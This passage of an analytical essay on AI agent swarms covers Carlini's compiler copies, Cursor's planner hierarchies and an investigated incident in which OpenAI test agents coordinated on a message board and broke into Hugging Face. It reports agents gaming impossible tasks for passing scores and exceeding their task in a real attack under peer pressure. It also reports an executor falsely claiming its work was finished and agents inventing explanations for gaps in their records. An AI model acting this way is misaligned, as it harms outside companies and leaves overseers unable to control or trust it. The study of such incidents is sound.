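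The copies had no orchestrator and sent one another no messages. Each session began with an empty context, and the copy learned the state of the work from notes, progress files and test results in the shared code, a form of stigmergy. After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, they had produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux operating system for three types of processor. It still relied on GCC, an established compiler, for one stage on ordinary PC processors, and the programs it produced were inefficient. Chris Lattner, who has built several well-known compilers, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to the developer Simon Willison (2026).

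At first the work was easy to divide, because the compiler failed many separate tests and each copy could pick a different one. But the copies treated the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, as one giant task. All sixteen hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, much as the thousand copies in the earlier example all chose the same "most sensible" task.

Carlini solved this with GCC. He wrote a test program that compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the copies' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files compiled by the copies' compiler. If it failed, the program could switch some of those files to GCC and try again until it had narrowed down the fault. Copies testing different files found different bugs, so they could work in parallel again.

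Some files worked separately but failed together, so the copies also had to search for the failing pairs. A thousand files form 499,500 pairs. Carlini used delta debugging, a technique that narrows down the failing combination without testing every pair, but it requires a test that clearly passes or fails. His main fix also required a finished compiler to compare against. Someone planning a company's entry into a new market has no finished strategy whose parts could replace the uncertain ones.

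The sixteen copies therefore worked without a leader, but Carlini did much of a leader's job. He wrote the tests the copies used to decide what to do next, gave some copies standing jobs such as merging duplicated code, and worked out how to split up the kernel. He says he spent most of his effort designing these surroundings.

### Planners and workers

Cursor stopped treating its agents as equals and gave them separate roles. In the next version, a planner wrote out the whole approach, an executor handed out the tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to run another. The system could go no faster than its slowest worker. Much like Shakey's planner, it also adjusted poorly to new problems, and some agents kept going in the wrong direction until the next cycle began.

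Lin's team then let the executor plan continuously instead of following a fixed plan. But the executor now had to plan, explore the code, hand out tasks, check on workers, review their work and merge it. It paused at random, did work itself, would not create more than a few tasks and reported that it had finished when it hadn't.

The final design gives each agent less to do. A root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It passes large parts of the goal to subplanners, which can divide them again. Workers take individual tasks, each in its own copy of the code, and don't communicate with one another. When a worker finishes, it sends one report on the work and any surprises or concerns to the planner that created the task. The planner reads the reports, looks at the latest code and keeps planning.

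The root planner is a centre, but the situated critique applies to it less strongly than to Shakey's planner. The root planner keeps receiving reports, can look at the current code at any time, and has no information about which worker has taken a task. The critique fits Cursor's earlier design better, because there the whole plan came first.

Two changes made the system less strict. Lin's team had added an integrator, an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to go through it. The team also stopped requiring the code to be free of errors every time an agent saved a change. Under that rule, one typo could halt the whole group while many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Without it, the code contained a small but steady number of errors, which Lin suggests fixing in a final pass before release. Shops take a similar approach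 when they accept an order before checking the stock and fix any problems later.

The system ran for a week without intervention and saved up to about 1,000 changes an hour. Lin later wrote that the browser "fell far short of polished software". In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Willison (2026) says he tried the browser and published screenshots, so it ran for at least one person outside Cursor.

### Rebuilding a database

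Later in 2026, Cursor gave an improved swarm a task that the old one had struggled with. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes how the agents had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without access to the original code, its tests or the internet. Lin's team ran both swarms with the same models and time budget, then checked how many answers each swarm's database got right in a test suite that the agents had never seen.

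After four hours, the new swarm's databases answered 73% to 85% of the queries correctly, depending on the models used, while the old swarm's answered 11% to 77%. The difference was largest when Grok 4.5, a model from xAI, did both the planning and the work. Every version of the new swarm later reached 100%.

| Run with Grok 4.5 | Old swarm (paused before two hours) | New swarm (four hours) |
|---|---|---|
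| Conflicts between agents' changes | over 70,000 | under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages of code | 54 | 9 |

Most of the drop in conflicts came from the new swarm saving fewer changes. The old swarm saved 68,000 changes, at about 70 times the new swarm's pace. If the new swarm kept up its early pace, it saved about 2,000 changes in four hours and had at most about one conflict for every two changes, compared with roughly one per change before. The new swarm still did better on the tests with fewer changes, which supports Lin's reading that much of the old swarm's activity was busywork.

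Both swarms had planners, so a hierarchy alone did not prevent these problems. Planners that didn't know about each other solved the same problem in different ways, and the old Grok run produced three separate packages for SQL, the database query language. Planners that did know about each other sometimes kept reversing each other's changes. Workers that ran into a conflict usually overwrote the other change or abandoned their own.

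Lin's team required planners to make the design decisions themselves and to ensure that no two branches of the hierarchy decided the same question. Agents recorded decisions in shared documents, and code that relied on a decision had to refer to the document. When two documents contradicted each other, a separate agent merged them. Another neutral agent settled conflicts between workers' changes. When a file grew too large, the system blocked further changes until an outside agent split it. Lin's team made these changes at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show which helped most.

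Nearly all these fixes centralise the decisions that affect several agents and leave other decisions where they were. As the earlier argument about local plans suggested, the centre has more to decide when agents' tasks share more details. In the SQLite project it had to specify a good deal. Lin writes that a strong planner gives detailed, explicit instructions, which cheaper models then follow. The planner can do this because the manual and the code contain nearly everything it needs to know.

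Using GPT-5.5 for every role cost $10,565. Using Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and the less expensive Composer 2.5 as worker cost $1,339 for similar quality. The planner produced a small fraction of the tokens but accounted for about two thirds of the cost.

In Cursor's system, groups whose planners and workers ran on different models built databases about as good as those from groups that used one model throughout. This bears on the fourth premise of the many-copies reply, which relies on copies having the same weights. Instructions and shared documents made the parts fit together, and having the same weights made little visible difference. It might matter more if agents had to guess what the others would do, but Cursor's design is meant to make guessing unnecessary.

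### A hierarchy that nobody designed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found one another on a shared message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining how the agents had worked together. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), their report, records more than 70,000 messages and files from about five days.

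The agents were mostly copies of one model that OpenAI had not released. In a post under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. No person was coordinating the agents. This case is therefore the closest one here to what the reply describes.

Roughly half of the messages and files shared information or ideas, and about a quarter were questions or requests. Many agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. At first, each asked for help with its own task. Within about a day, agents with different tasks had formed larger projects to look for a solution that would work for all of them.

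When the agent that started the board was running low on budget, it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. The newcomer became the main organiser. It complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of them on. During its active periods, it sent about 10% of the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work from it, directly or through others. With such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly half.

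By these figures, the organiser was influential but was not a central planner, since other agents made about nine in ten assignments. Leadership also changed with the work. When hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face, a different agent became an important coordinator because it had made a key discovery.

The agents also developed rules for shared files and code. One agent could own a shared file, and others could ask everyone to hold off changing it or veto a proposed step. When one file disappeared and its owner didn't answer, a teammate with a spare copy looked up how the group had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked it. The rules worked less well elsewhere. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier step, heard nothing and went ahead. Another asked everyone to hold off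 changing shared code and was furious to find that somebody had overwritten it.

Mailboxes took longer to catch on. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox that nobody ever used. About five hours later, a second agent, struggling with an overcrowded board, apparently had the same idea independently. Others started copying it the next day. Near the end, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages, although one acted on a signature without checking it. The signatures could show that two messages came from the same sender, but not that the sender had any authority.

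Many agents helped the group to their own disadvantage. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own test result, because the findings might help the others. This supports the idea that copies can share an aim and act on it together. However, the aim was not the one OpenAI had given them. They also pursued it through messages and assignments, so the outcome was not just the sum of separate reactions.

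Before the attack, most of the group's joint work rested on a wrong belief about how the test would be scored. The agents had taken this belief from a published paper, and the first organiser passed it on with its notes. The group corrected another mistake quickly. One agent announced, on thin evidence, that its computer and others would restart at a predictable time. The prediction failed, and other agents rejected the theory. Agents could see whether a restart happened, but their runs ended before they could learn their scores. The group seems to have corrected errors only when agents could see evidence against them.

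Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at that stage quickly joined in. One wrote in its reasoning, "peers doing it. We should continue." An agent acting alone might have reached the same conclusion, but the others' example clearly made it easier.

Around 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same time, and activity dropped sharply. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the group stopped them. Because so many ordinary members stopped too, we can't tell from this whether the group depended on its leaders.

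Understanding AI points out that the agents may have brought some of these habits from OpenAI's training for joint work. But Lin says the models in Cursor's browser project were not explicitly trained for their hierarchy. The two cases suggest that leaders appear both when designers add them and when agents have to deal with duplicated work themselves.

### Rules for a piece of bone meal

Organising work can also take longer than doing it, as it did for the 50 Minecraft agents that became bureaucratic. Researchers at the start-up investor Y Combinator and Olam Labs had given them three hours to build a thriving civilisation. Tyson reports that after zombies killed many of them on the first night, the group became cautious and abandoned many of its ambitious projects. Four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal and one block of wheat.

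The Minecraft agents spent 44 agent-minutes preventing a clash that would have wasted one piece of bone meal. OpenAI's agents also appointed owners, but for files that many others relied on, where a clash could destroy hours of work. The Minecraft agents seem to have used a sensible rule without asking whether the situation called for it. This is weak evidence, since it comes from an informal trial with one such group and a news report that doesn't show how well a smaller or differently organised group would have done.

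The makers of Project Sid, a 2024 Minecraft experiment with up to a thousand agents, also had to introduce mechanisms to keep the society from collapsing, according to BBC Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village*. According to Digital Humanity's *What is Project Sid?*, the agents made technical progress most efficiently when they communicated less and concentrated on their own goals.

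### No control groups and hardly any opponents

None of these projects compared the group with best-of-N or with one agent that had the same total budget. Cursor ran Opus 4.8 and another strong model, Fable 5, alone on the SQLite task but graded the results only informally, and Lin draws no conclusions from them. When Carlini gave earlier models the same compiler project, Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working compiler but not one that handled large real programs. The model clearly mattered, but how much sixteen copies added is unknown. Wijk and colleagues believe that OpenAI's agents achieved things together that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. They are well placed to judge, but they had no such agent to compare. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run also lacked this comparison.

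Cursor's switch from equal agents to planners comes closer to a comparison, but Lin's team changed models along the way and kept adjusting the planners long after dropping the equal agents. Equal agents might have done better with Carlini's separate locks or a newer model. But Cursor's equal agents failed, and the compiler team's agents crowded onto the same kernel bug, because no agent was responsible for dividing up the work. I therefore doubt that better locks alone would have been enough.

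Most of these accounts also come from companies describing their own products. In January 2026 Lin wrote that workers were "already capable of handling conflicts themselves", but in a later post he said they were bad at it and tended to discard somebody's work. Cursor corrected its own claim, but an outsider couldn't easily have done so. The Hugging Face investigators were independent and took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators used AI agents to read most of the transcripts. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), these agents sometimes missed evidence or were confidently wrong. The investigation covered only agents that had used the board, a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had started.

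Software gives agents unusually quick and clear feedback. Cursor allows an agent to break a central part of the program on purpose if it leaves a comment explaining why. The compiler then reports an error wherever other code depended on the old version, and each affected agent finds the comment and updates its own part. Nobody has to work out in advance which agents the change affects. A company that changes its negotiating position has no comparable way to find everyone who relied on the old one. Carlini warns that even in software the tests must be nearly perfect, or the copies will solve the wrong problem.

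Without such checks, a mistaken note can persist. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* draws on AI Village, a long-running project in which agents from several companies work alongside one another. An agent that notices a gap in its records may invent a plausible explanation. During that session, it can often check the explanation against the record of its actions, but after enough rounds of summarising, only the explanation remains. The next agent treats it as fact, and others may base decisions on it.

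None of these runs put many copies to work on a common aim in separate real-world settings, against people who respond to what they do. Copies of a popular AI model talk to huge numbers of people at once, but they serve different users and have no common plan. The Minecraft researchers set teams of ten agents against each other in one game, and in another, GPT agents beat Claude agents six games to one. Tyson reports that the researchers thought the GPT agents behaved more like a hive, while the Claude agents had a single leader but decided democratically. The teams ran on different models, so their organisation may not explain the result. Both sides were also AI agents in a game.

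The Hugging Face incident comes closest, because the agents faced a real company. But most of the group had already stopped running when Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, so the company's response barely tested the group's ability to adapt. One remaining agent concluded that an overloaded service had probably caused the lockout and decided to wait. The agents also passed up their clearest chance to deal with a person. One asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as social engineering.
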